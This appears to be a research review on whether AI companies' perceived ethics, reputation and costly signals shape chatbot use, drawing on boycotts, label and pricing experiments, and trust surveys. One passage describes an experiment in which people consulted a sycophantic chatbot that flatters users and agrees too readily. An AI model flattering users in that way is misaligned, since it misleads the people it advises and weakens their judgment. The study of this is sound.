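In *How will OpenAI compete* (February 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that ordinary users can barely tell chatbots apart, so competition moves to brand and distribution. By "brand", he meant mostly familiarity. Google and Meta can put an assistant inside products that people already open every day, and both had gained users quickly. Claude regularly came top in tests of ability, yet few consumers had heard of it. Evans's argument is as much a problem for the view that the best model wins users as for the view that a good reputation does.

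Evans also noted that most people use ChatGPT lightly. In 2025, 80% of its users sent fewer than 1,000 messages, or under three a day. Someone who asks it a few questions a week has little reason to look into the company's ethics.

The best evidence that defaults and habit shape use comes from web search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop internet users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group of Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. Those who accepted came to think better of Bing's quality, and a third of them, or about 19% of everyone offered the money, chose to keep it after the payments stopped.

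Another group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for only two days. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using it. Of those, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. Making Bing's results worse lowered people's opinion of them but reduced its share by only 3.4 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The lesson for the usefulness view is that people come to approve of what they have tried, and often keep using the product they already have. But the experiment measured opinions of quality, and nobody had a moral reason to prefer either company.

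Zou found a similar pattern among chatbots. Of people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% placed it among the three platforms they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. The gap for ChatGPT was 24 points. Zou concluded that trust in newer platforms comes from use and not from reputation, but acknowledged that a single survey can't show whether trust or use came first. Selection could explain much of the difference between Claude and ChatGPT. About 86% of the people surveyed had used ChatGPT in the past month, so its users include many who don't particularly like OpenAI. Only 34% had used Claude, and people who seek out a less familiar product may do so because they already trust its maker.

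Another of Zou's results is better evidence for the usefulness view. Among people who ranked both platforms for trust, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, but Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Claude came close to ChatGPT only in coding, where it had a third of users. What a chatbot does well therefore seems to matter more than how much people trust it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, mostly from technology forums, in late 2025. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher out of 5 than those who had come to it from a competitor, which suggests that early habits last. Users gave practical reasons for their choices, such as ChatGPT's interface and Claude's answers. But none of the nine reasons the survey offered, which included price, speed and content policy, concerned the company's conduct,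 so the survey could not have found that conduct mattered. Among active users, 82% had used at least two chatbots. Habit therefore protects a company in trouble less, because a person who already has a second app can easily leave the first.

### Why a boycott may not matter

The most direct test of whether moral disapproval affects use is a boycott. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT, and it grew sharply after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. The campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures, less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero estimated what OpenAI would lose if 10 million people left, far more than apparently had. If 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers and about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4%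 of its $30 billion revenue target (Romero calculated 0.33%).

People who care enough to join a boycott may be more likely than average to pay for ChatGPT. Zou found that 25% of American ChatGPT users in her sample had bought their own subscription. At that rate, losing 10 million users would cost OpenAI about $50 million a month, or 2% of its target. The company would notice the loss but could easily survive it. Romero noted that ChatGPT's share of the American market had already been falling for a year before the boycott, as rivals improved.

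Ten million people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but their arrival would transform a rival with a few tens of millions. Moral disapproval might therefore be enough to make a smaller competitor successful, even if it is too weak to bring down the leading company.

Such gains may not last. In 2020, customers called for a boycott of Goya, an American food company, after its chief executive praised President Trump, and Trump's supporters bought Goya products to show approval. Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022) found in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* that Goya's sales rose by 22% but returned to normal within three weeks. Sales rose by 56% in heavily Republican counties and did not fall strongly in heavily Democratic ones. Latino shoppers, Goya's core customers, did not significantly cut their purchases.

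These are actual purchases, so hypothetical bias can't explain them. But Goya's new customers had to decide to buy again every time they shopped, while a chatbot subscription renews by itself and an app stays on the phone. The inattention that Allcott and colleagues found could therefore preserve a chatbot's gains long after the outrage has passed.

### Conduct that costs something

People who hold the costly-signal view agree that a good reputation can help a company, but doubt that a company can get one by describing itself well. Fast Company wrote, "It's easy to have values when they cost you nothing." The trade publication PRNEWS similarly argued in *Anthropic Walked the Walk* that a company earns trust by defending its values under pressure.

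The theory comes mainly from the study of international conflict. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that people can't credibly reveal what they privately know when others are aware that they have a reason to misrepresent it. An AI company knows whether it would sacrifice profit for a principle, but the public learns nothing when it says it would, because a company that wouldn't has just as much reason to say the same.

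An act is informative if a committed company would perform it and a purely profit-seeking one would not. Call the cost of the act *C*, the money the company expects to earn from the better reputation *R*, and the value it places on the principle for its own sake *V*. A company will act if *R* + *V* is greater than *C*. For a profit-seeking company *V* is zero, so the act separates the two kinds when

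*R* < *C* < *R* + *V*.

Suppose refusing a contract costs $200 million and the resulting admiration would bring in $120 million. A profit-seeking company would lose $80 million by refusing, so it signs. A committed company that values its principle at $150 million refuses, because the principle and the admiration are together worth $270 million to it, more than the contract. Anyone who sees the refusal can therefore tell that the company is committed.

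Now suppose that admiration for refusing would bring in $250 million. Both companies would refuse, so refusing would no longer distinguish the principled company from the other. This is an inherent problem for the costly-signal view, because the more reliably a principled act wins customers, the weaker it is as evidence of principle.

Evidence usually falls somewhere between conclusive and worthless. An observer might think there is a 30% chance that a company is committed, and expect committed companies to refuse such a contract 90% of the time and uncommitted companies 10% of the time. A refusal should then raise the observer's estimate to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If refusing were popular enough that uncommitted companies would do it 60% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 39%.

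Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They define a costly signal as a statement or action that will make the sender lose something if it backs down, and they distinguish four kinds. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can spend money at the start that it can't get back, for example on testing facilities, or accept recurring costs, such as continuing outside verification. It can also make investments it may later recover, such as research into models whose workings people can understand.

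Tying hands can be both conduct and advertising. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says that "talk is cheap," but a promise made to a large audience can become damaging to break. Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl commercial that Claude would carry no advertisements. If Anthropic introduced them, millions of people could accuse it of lying. The commercial was therefore partly an image campaign and partly a commitment, whereas one that only called Anthropic trustworthy would not have committed it to anything.

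### When the signal fails

A company's sacrifice can fail to persuade people because it cost less than it appeared to. When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to lift its restrictions on military use, it risked a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). The contract was worth about 2% of the $9 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) judged that the company could afford the loss and that giving in could have damaged trust in it within the AI industry. The Pentagon's threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk was more serious, since the label could have damaged its partnerships with other businesses. The refusal would seem less impressive to someone who considered only the contract than to someone who also considered the label.

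The public also has to see the cost. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Dario Amodei says Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022 to avoid starting an arms race, a decision he called "very commercially expensive". Hardly anyone outside the company could have known about it at the time. The sacrifice may have been real, but the public has only Amodei's account of it, and such an account is easy to give. The same is true of his remark, reported by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic's safety work makes commercial pressure harder to bear.

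People who see the same act can also disagree about whether the company is sincere and whether its cause is good. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) considers how easily a company could fake a signal, how the signal's meaning depends on the audience, and how that meaning changes once companies have an incentive to send it. Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* treated Anthropic's refusal as a performance over hypothetical dangers that happened to improve its image. Someone who believes that AI companies ought to help the armed forces might accept Anthropic's sacrifice as evidence that it was sincere and still think worse of it, and might regard OpenAI's willingness to sign as the public-spirited choice.

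A company can lose the trust it gained from one action by taking another. In the week of the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic also loosened some of its own safety commitments, citing competition, as TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) described. Customers who noticed both had reason to doubt what either meant.

A more basic doubt is whether ordinary customers reason this way at all. Most of the theory concerns governments, which employ people to study their rivals' intentions. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues for credible signals in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, but the audiences he has in mind are militaries and competing companies, which might cut corners on safety if they feared that others would take advantage of them.

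Chernev and Blair's tooth-whitener experiment suggests that consumers use a simpler rule. The company's donations to UNICEF were the same in both versions, but they improved ratings only when a news story reported them. People seem to have responded more to the source of the information than to the company's sacrifice. If so, a cheap act that journalists praise could help a company more than an expensive one that it advertises itself.

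### Five questions that separate the answers

The three views agree that some users will always leave over a scandal and that a useless chatbot will fail no matter how admirable the company behind it is. Their predictions differ on five points.

| Question | Goodness view | Usefulness view | Costly-signal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does goodness change choices when the products are equal? | Yes, and people will pay extra for it | Barely, and price or quality easily outweighs it | Yes, if the evidence is a costly act |
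| Does stated distrust carry into use? | Yes, distrustful people use less or switch | No, use can grow while trust falls | Only when one company stands out from the rest by its conduct |
| Does an effect in the market last? | Yes, as long as the good opinion does | No, unless newcomers find the product better | Yes, until the company backs down |
| Can paid campaigns produce the effect? | Yes, if people believe them | They can bring awareness and trial, but not through approval | No, unless they bind the company |
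| Does bad conduct cost more than good conduct earns? | Both matter, to a similar degree | Neither matters much | Yes, because bad conduct is harder to fake |

When products are equal, the goodness and usefulness views differ on how large the effect of reputation should be. If people's preference for the better company vanishes when the other chatbot costs a dollar less, that would support the usefulness view. If the preference survives a price difference of several dollars, that would support the goodness view, provided that people also pay the difference with real money. To test the costly-signal view, an experimenter would have to compare a company that made a sacrifice with one that only made a claim.

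Distrust may affect how people use a chatbot before it affects whether they use it. A distrustful person might keep asking for recipes but stop discussing their health, and counts of users would not show the change. The goodness view would be hard to defend if people who distrust a company used its chatbot as often, and for matters as private, as people who trust the company.

An effect that lasts is harder to interpret than one that fades. If people try Claude because they admire Anthropic and are still using it a year later, defenders of the goodness view can credit their admiration. Defenders of the usefulness view can reply that admiration led them to try Claude but the product kept them using it, as experience with Bing did for a third of the people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to use it. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what these users would do if their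 opinion of Anthropic worsened while Claude stayed the same.

A paid campaign can increase use by telling people that a product exists, without improving anyone's opinion of the company. Evidence for the goodness view would therefore need to show that people who saw the campaign came to think better of the company and then used its product more. A rise in downloads alone would fit the usefulness view just as well.

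On the costly-signal view, bad conduct should affect a company's reputation more than good conduct. A selfish company may do good for show, but no company does harm in order to look selfish, so observers can take bad conduct at face value. *AI-washing* (2025), an experiment on companies' claims about their use of AI, found that people judged a company that secretly used AI much more harshly than one that truthfully said it did not use AI. But Goya's supporters affected its sales more than its critics did. That may be because buying an extra can of beans takes less effort than giving up a familiar brand.

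## Experiments that vary how good an AI product or company appears

Chatbots differ in ability, price and fame as well as in their makers' conduct, so market figures alone can't show whether conduct matters to users. Experimenters can remove the other differences by giving everyone the same product, or the same description of one, and varying only how good the product or its maker appears. If the goodness view is right, people should prefer the version that seems better, even when it costs somewhat more.

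### Traffic-light labels on invented products

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a label modeled on the colored nutrition scores found on European food. In the study, 100 German speakers living in Germany or Austria each rated 16 fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, shown with computer-generated pictures and invented brand logos. Four of the products had a green light for high trustworthiness, four a yellow light, four a red light and four no label. Half of the products in each group also had a short advertising line. Pfeuffer paired pictures, logos and labels at random so that the products' appearance would not systematically favor any color.

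Before giving their ratings, participants read that the color showed how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, which include technical robustness, privacy and the well-being of society. A green light therefore indicated both that a product worked safely and that it did good, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green. Pfeuffer reports the results as Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. The factor was above 10¹⁶⁰ for all three measures. That is overwhelming evidence that the colors had some effect, but Bayes factors do not measure an effect's size. An effect is unsurprising, since participants had just learned what the colors meant and knew almost nothing else about the products.

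Participants then compared pairs of labels and stated what percentage more they would pay for a product with the better label. They offered the smallest premium for yellow over red and larger premiums when the better label was green. Nobody had to pay, and the wording of the question encouraged people to name a premium.

Finally, participants saw the logos again, without the products, and rated each brand from 1 to 9. The label colors made no difference to these ratings, and the data were about 25 times more likely if the labels had no effect on opinions of the brand than if they had one. A green label had improved opinions of a fridge but not of the company that supposedly made it. Pfeuffer's explanation is that each logo appeared beside its label only once, and people usually need several such pairings before their feeling about one thing carries over to another. Participants also had to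 keep 16 made-up names apart. Their situation was very different from that of a ChatGPT user who sees OpenAI in the news every week, so the result is weak evidence about famous companies. But it suggests that a company can't count on one well-rated product to improve its reputation.

People judged products without a label much as they judged those with a yellow one. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in the unlabeled products was 2.54 for fridges and 2.41 for voice assistants, so "intermediate" here means mildly distrustful. Pfeuffer found the same pattern in an earlier study of privacy labels. In theory, buyers should think worse of an unlabeled product than of a yellow one, since a maker with a good score would want to display it. Pfeuffer's participants had no reason to suspect a hidden bad score, but real shoppers may not suspect one either. If they don't, a careless company gains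 by saying nothing about its conduct, which is why Pfeuffer wants the law to require labels.

The advertising lines had no effect on trust, acceptance or intention to use, with or without a label. They were vague ("Listens. Thinks things through."), so more specific claims might do better. The labels had more effect on participants who trusted AI more in general or knew more about it, who gave higher ratings to green products and lower ratings to red ones.

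### Calling an AI "trustworthy", or warning people about it

Companies more often describe their AI as trustworthy than give it a graded label that lets buyers compare products. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested whether the word has any effect. They randomly assigned 478 people to read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", both attributed to experts. Everyone then read three scenarios about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer, which differed between the groups only in the key word and words derived from it.

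After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how accountable and how blameworthy the AI was, and how confident they would feel driving with it and learning to drive with it. The two groups' averages differed by 0.02 to 0.08 points, and chance could explain all four differences.

The word "trustworthy" did affect some answers to eight general questions about driving technology. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI had 63% higher odds of giving a higher rating to the statement that such technologies "care about our well-being". They also had 40% higher odds of doing so for the statement that the technology would be easy to learn, but that result only just reached statistical significance. With eight questions, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one result will reach that threshold by luck. The well-being result is strong enough to remain significant after a correction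 for this.

The "trustworthy" group saw the AI as more benevolent but did not report a stronger intention to use it. The best estimate was 8% lower odds in that group, with a margin of error from 34% lower to 27% higher, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that participants may just have repeated what they had read when they rated the AI's benevolence, because the definition they were given stated that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms.

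Warning labels can also make a chatbot appear worse. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people each discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Some saw no label, while others saw a plain notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning about its impact. The plain notice made no detectable difference. The sycophancy warning reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations, trust in its performance by 0.11, and the stated likelihood of returning to it by 0.15. The impact warning had similar effects.

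These effects are very small. If one person were picked at random from the group that saw the sycophancy warning and another from the group that saw no label, the unwarned person would be more likely to return about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Participants who saw the warnings felt as understood and cared for as those who did not, and the warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced them.

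Pfeuffer's participants had only a label to go on, while these people also had a conversation. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the conversation weakened the label's effect. But the usefulness view would predict this, and users of real chatbots have had many conversations with them.

### The words "artificial intelligence"

Older research asked whether mentioning AI puts buyers off. *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (Cicek, Gursoy and Lu, 2024) reports experiments with more than 1,000 US adults. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that only one included the words "artificial intelligence". People who saw those words were less likely to say they would buy the television. The effect appeared in all eight product and service categories tested, and was stronger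 for risky purchases such as medical devices and financial services. Cicek attributed the effect to a loss of emotional trust.

That finding now looks partly out of date. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal* describes a later analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, who pooled 440 experiments involving more than 76,000 people over two decades. Resistance to AI had fallen steadily, especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and people's judgment of AI's usefulness had become almost neutral. The remaining resistance was strongest toward robots and in areas such as transport, law and welfare, where mistakes do serious harm. This fits the stronger effect that Cicek and colleagues found for risky purchases.

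Neither result is very relevant to the choice between two chatbots, because everyone who opens ChatGPT or Claude knows that it is AI. They matter more to companies that add AI to televisions or banking apps, whose customers can still choose a version without it.

### The same answers under another company's name

The most direct test of how a company's reputation affects people would give them the same chatbot under different companies' names. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, came close to this, but with invented companies. In April 2026 they recruited 403 US adults. Half read that they would be talking to DiscoveryAI, a new chatbot from an American company, and the other half that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese company. Both groups actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's opinion on government surveillance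 or social media for three rounds.

Before the conversation, participants rated the chatbot on an existing scale based on Mayer and colleagues' theory of trust. Ratings of benevolence and integrity, which Liu and colleagues call human-like trust, were 0.26 standard deviations lower for the Chinese chatbot, but ratings of competence were the same. Participants therefore thought the makers equally able but not equally well-meaning, which is the combination needed to test the goodness view.

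The lower trust did not make people resist the chatbot's arguments. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants moved on average from 25 to 36 toward the position the chatbot defended, and the country of origin made no detectable difference. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.28 standard deviations. The country of origin also did not affect how objective people found the chatbot or how often they conceded a point.

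Liu and colleagues kept only participants who could recall the chatbot's name and country, so inattention can't explain the result. But participants did not choose their chatbot, so the experiment could not test whether distrust of a Chinese developer would keep someone from opening its app. Nationality is also an imperfect measure of how good a company appears. An American may doubt a Chinese company's intentions toward the United States without thinking that it harms society in general.

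In the same data, answers about benevolence and integrity were almost perfectly correlated (0.97), so the researchers merged the two. People may form one impression of a developer's character and use it to answer every question about its morals, in which case measuring goodness in finer detail would add little.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini graded texts under true and false names. Texts written by Claude scored about 60% when labeled correctly and 18% when labeled as Gemini's. The judges were language models, which have learned from what people write about these brands, so the experiment can't show how human customers would react. It does show how much a name can change a language model's score for the same text.

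Researchers who study human buyers have often treated such reactions as a nuisance. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), people bid for texts by four leading models, from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers replaced the models' names with letters because brand effects in the AI market are "potent" and would have distorted the bids. Showing the names to some participants would have revealed how much each name changed the bids. But that figure would still have combined the effects of a company's moral reputation, its fame and people's memories of its chatbot.

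Experiments can isolate the effect of a company's reputation for conduct by using fictional companies. Prissé and colleagues did this and found that transparency and public communication increased trust, but their participants did not choose among products.

### What people say they would pay

Trust in AI seems to matter more to whether people would pay for it than to how much they would pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people on what they would pay for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The median answer ranged from $2 a month for help with mental health to $8.99 for help at work. With each additional unit of trust in AI, the odds that someone would pay anything were 1.52 times as high. If half the people at one level of trust would pay, about 60% would one unit higher. Among those who would pay, trust was not significantly related to the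 amount. This was not an experiment, so enthusiasm for AI might explain both trust and willingness to pay. The survey also measured trust in AI, not in any company.

Choice experiments can show what people give up for a moral feature. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), Carroll, Zhou and colleagues asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to imagine using AI for medical care, a loan application or education. Each person chose 11 times between two systems. Each system came with four of 11 ethical principles, worded as its designers' aims, such as being "designed to be fair in operation".

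People gave the most weight to privacy, followed by fairness and transparency, and the least to sustainability and solidarity. The most popular principles mainly protect the person using the system, while the least popular mostly benefit other people. This counts somewhat against the goodness view, which assumes that users care how a company treats everyone else.

The preferences were also weak. The estimates imply that about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity. On average, the statistical model gave the system a person actually chose a probability of about 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Carroll and colleagues found that the largest group of participants, 47%, had no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. The preferences were this weak even though the two systems differed only in ethics.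 Differences in price, speed and accuracy would probably have reduced the influence of the principles further.

### A worked calculation

Zou's choice experiment with American AI users did include a price, and Zou estimated the value of a promise of no human review at $11.20 a month. How far to trust that figure depends on how Zou calculated it.

The method assumes that a plan's utility is the sum of the utilities of its features and its price, plus a random element. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the utilities of two plans without the random element, the probability that a person chooses the first is

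*P*₁ = exp(*V*₁) ÷ [exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂)].

A computer finds the coefficients, the weights on each feature and on price, that best fit the choices people made. The willingness to pay for a feature is then

WTP = −*β*(feature) ÷ *β*(price).

The minus sign is there because the price coefficient is negative. Zou published dollar values and changes in probability but not the coefficients, which are easy to recover approximately. The promise of no human review raised the probability of choosing a plan by 11.6 percentage points and was worth $11.20, so each dollar of price lowered the probability by 11.6 ÷ 11.20 = 1.04 points. When two plans are about equally attractive, a change in utility changes the probability by a quarter as much. The coefficients are therefore about 4 × 0.116 = 0.464 for the promise and 4 × −0.0104 = −0.0414 for each dollar. Dividing one by the other gives

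0.464 ÷ 0.0414 = $11.20 a month.

With these coefficients one can predict how many people would choose a plan with each promise over an otherwise identical plan without it.

| Promise | Coefficient | Worth per month | Would choose it at the same price | At $5 more | At $10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 0.464 | $11.20 | 61% | 56% | 51% |
| No sponsored answers | 0.267 | $6.46 | 57% | 52% | 46% |
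| No training on conversations | 0.123 | $2.97 | 53% | 48% | 43% |

A majority would choose each of the three promises at the same price, so all three pass a mild test of the goodness view. A majority would still choose two of them at $5 more. People also put a higher dollar value on the promises when the stakes were higher. They valued a promise of no human review at $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive.

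But the model also predicts that about 40% of people would choose a $20 plan over an identical $10 one, which few would do with their own money. If the cause is careless clicking, the dollar estimates should be little affected, because carelessness shrinks all the coefficients in the same proportion and leaves their ratios unchanged. It would be more worrying if people gave too little weight to price in particular because they were not spending anything. If real money made them twice as sensitive to price, the estimated value of no human review would halve to $5.60.

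Zou also excluded the option of taking neither plan from the estimates, so the dollar values apply only to people who would choose a plan. In the same survey, 68% of ChatGPT's users had no paid plan. Most users worried about their privacy, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan that protected it better.

The plans in this experiment had no company names, and every promise protected the buyer. The results therefore show that people value considerate treatment, but they don't measure what people would pay for a developer's better safety record or effect on society. A direct test would vary the developer's name, its record and the price in the same set of choices, which neither Zou nor Carroll and colleagues did.

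### Choices with real money

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people shop with coins that the researchers later converted into cash at 50 to the dollar. Participants could take a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins, or hand over personal data to have an AI personalize the basket, which made it worth 35. In some groups, the data might then leak to a seller, who would use it to charge 30 coins more in a later round.

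A leak costs money and may also feel like a betrayal. To separate the two effects, the researchers created a neutral group whose members handed over the same data but risked the same 30 coins in a lottery instead of a leak. Half of all participants knew that the chance of losing the coins was 30%, which made the AI worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, more than the standard basket. The other half knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%.

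When people knew the odds, about half of them used the AI, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When the odds were vague, 56% of the neutral lottery group used it, compared with 42% of those who risked a leak of their preferences and 34% of those who risked a leak of their age, gender and income. The threat of a leak thus reduced use by 14 to 22 percentage points, although the money at stake was the same.

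Users of real chatbots rarely know the exact odds of different outcomes, so a good reputation might help a company by making the worst outcomes seem less likely. This is an inference, because the companies in the experiment had no reputations.

Participants could then bid for a label that guaranteed there would be no leak in a second round. The price was drawn at random, so their best strategy was to bid what the label was worth to them. In money, the label could be worth at most 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average (35 cents), and people who had not used it bid 13.6 (27 cents). Erlei and colleagues see this as strong demand for a guarantee of privacy.

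The study's results also suggest that people may have been paying for certainty, or just picking a number in the middle, rather than rewarding good conduct. Bids were about the same in the neutral group, whose members were paying only to avoid the lottery. The permitted bids ran from 0 to 30, so an undecided person who chose the middle would also have bid 15. The clearest sign that conduct mattered is that, after learning the outcome, participants whose data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins, while those who had lost the lottery did not.

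Researchers can use the same kind of auction to sell access to real chatbots. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people talk to AI assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then pick one assistant at random and sell access at cost to anyone who bid at least that much. This auction could measure the dollar value of a company's reputation if the researchers told different bidders different things about the company behind the same assistant.

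### Fair Trade coffee

The best evidence on whether shoppers will pay for products that benefit strangers comes from coffee. The Fair Trade label certifies better terms for farmers and doesn't benefit the person drinking the coffee, so it is closer to perceived social goodness than a privacy guarantee is. In *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) put the label on the two best-selling bulk coffees in 26 stores of a large US grocery chain and compared sales with those under a placebo label that had no ethical message.

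At the same price, sales of the two coffees were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. When the researchers raised prices, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady after an 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase, which would have cut its revenue by about a quarter. Some shoppers will therefore pay more for an ethical product, but bargain hunters mostly won't.

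Appearing ethical might help a chatbot about as much as it helps coffee, or more, since most people use chatbots for free and choosing the more ethical company's product costs them nothing extra. But it might also help less, because chatbot users seldom compare companies after the first download and usually have only the company's word for its conduct, whereas coffee buyers see rival bags side by side every time they shop and an independent organization vouches for the label.

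Unlike the coffee study, none of the AI experiments above recorded what people bought or installed in everyday life. A comparable test would need an app store to show some visitors an independent rating of each chatbot's developer, show others a placebo, and count the downloads, renewals and cancellations that followed. Erlei and colleagues note that in other researchers' field experiments on privacy, many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for the option that protected their privacy better.

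## Why use rises while trust falls

The public has had several years to act on its distrust, far longer than the minutes an experiment lasts. In the Morning Consult tracking that Laughlin presents, US chatbot use rose from 31% to 49% over the two years to April 2026, and most of the rise came from daily and weekly users. Average net trust in AI brands fell from about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5.

For most of that time, however, trust and use rose together. Net trust was 6.2 in January 2025 and roughly doubled by October. Trust fell while use kept growing for only about six months. It dropped by 3.6 points in that period but remained above its January 2025 level.

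Trust changed less in a second series of surveys. *Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it* (Lee, 2025) reports 14 surveys of about 500 Americans each, which the research company Conjointly ran between June 2023 and December 2025. The share who used ChatGPT frequently rose from 11% to 23%, and the share who had tried it only once or a few times rose from 18% to 31%. The share who agreed that AI software is trustworthy stayed between 26% and 35%, with no upward trend after the end of 2023.

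Trust averaged 44% among ChatGPT users and 20% among other people. If using ChatGPT caused the whole 24-point gap, the 25-point growth in the share of people using it should have raised public trust by about six points (0.25 × 24). Some of that rise could have come in 2023, but the rest should appear in the later surveys, which show no upward drift. This suggests that trusting people were quicker to try ChatGPT, or that something else lowered trust while use was raising it.

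### Whether distrustful people use AI less

The people who distrust AI may mostly be different from those who use it. The Next Web (2026) reported that in a February Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% used chatbots and 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly. As few as 8% of adults could have done both.

In *What Companies Need to Know About AI's Trust Problem*, a survey by the reputation consultancy Caliber, more than 40% of respondents used an AI tool several times a week, but only 19% agreed that AI content is factually accurate. At least a fifth of respondents therefore used AI tools frequently without agreeing that their content is accurate, and the real share is probably much larger.

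Distrust does go with lower use, though. In December 2025, 54% of Conjointly's respondents had used ChatGPT. Combined with Lee's average trust levels for users and non-users, this implies that about 72% of people who considered AI software trustworthy had tried ChatGPT, compared with 45% of everyone else. The true difference that month was probably smaller, because users' trust had recently fallen. Even distrustful people seem quite likely to use a chatbot.

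Distrustful users might also limit themselves to a few harmless tasks. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) surveyed 934 people and found that those whose trust was one standard deviation higher used AI 0.31 standard deviations more often and for a wider range of purposes, by 0.18 standard deviations. Trust was more closely related to how often people used AI than to the variety of uses. Like Lee's and Caliber's figures, these concern trust in the technology, and trust in a particular company may be less closely linked to use.

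### Personal benefits and public harms

People might also use AI happily while worrying about its effect on others. If so, they would expect it to help them personally, and users would be about as worried for society as non-users. Laughlin found that Americans expect AI to do more good than harm over five years in healthcare (+14) and in their daily lives (+7), but more harm than good to democracy and elections (−16) and to children (−14). Lee found that 59% of ChatGPT users and 61% of non-users wanted governments to pause the advance of AI until developers can make it safe.

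Americans are also more willing to use AI themselves than to be judged by it. Quirk's, a market research magazine, reported that 25% trusted AI to evaluate job candidates fairly, while 61% would use it to help them get a job. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 34% would let AI help with hiring decisions as long as it did not make the final one. People can also come to see AI as more capable while welcoming it less. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026 the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving and six for financial advice.

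Some of the harms people fear from AI fall on users as well as the public. Privacy had the worst score of any area in Laughlin's survey (−24), and respondents expected AI to hurt job opportunities for people like themselves (−8). Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI rises with the hours they spend using it. The fear is concentrated among people who use AI for core work such as programming, rather than for drafting text. Workers seem to learn by using AI how much of their job it could do, so a useful product can make people more worried about AI.

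Users and non-users support a pause at nearly equal rates, which suggests that people who fear for society don't avoid chatbots because of that fear. This is a problem for the goodness view. But wanting a pause is a judgment on the whole industry. Someone who thinks every developer is equally reckless has no better one to switch to, and so might still respond if one company clearly behaved better than the rest.

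### Lack of choice and lack of opinion

Employer requirements may account for some AI use, but they can't explain its rapid growth in personal activities. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that between April and November 2025, the share of adults using AI at least occasionally for personal activities rose from 54% to 73% among those under 30 and from 36% to 50% among those aged 60 and over. Some respondents may have counted AI that companies added to software they already used, such as search engine summaries they never asked for. But only 23% of Laughlin's respondents agreed that AI companies force their products on consumers, compared with 39% who agreed that people have used the products to spread misinformation.

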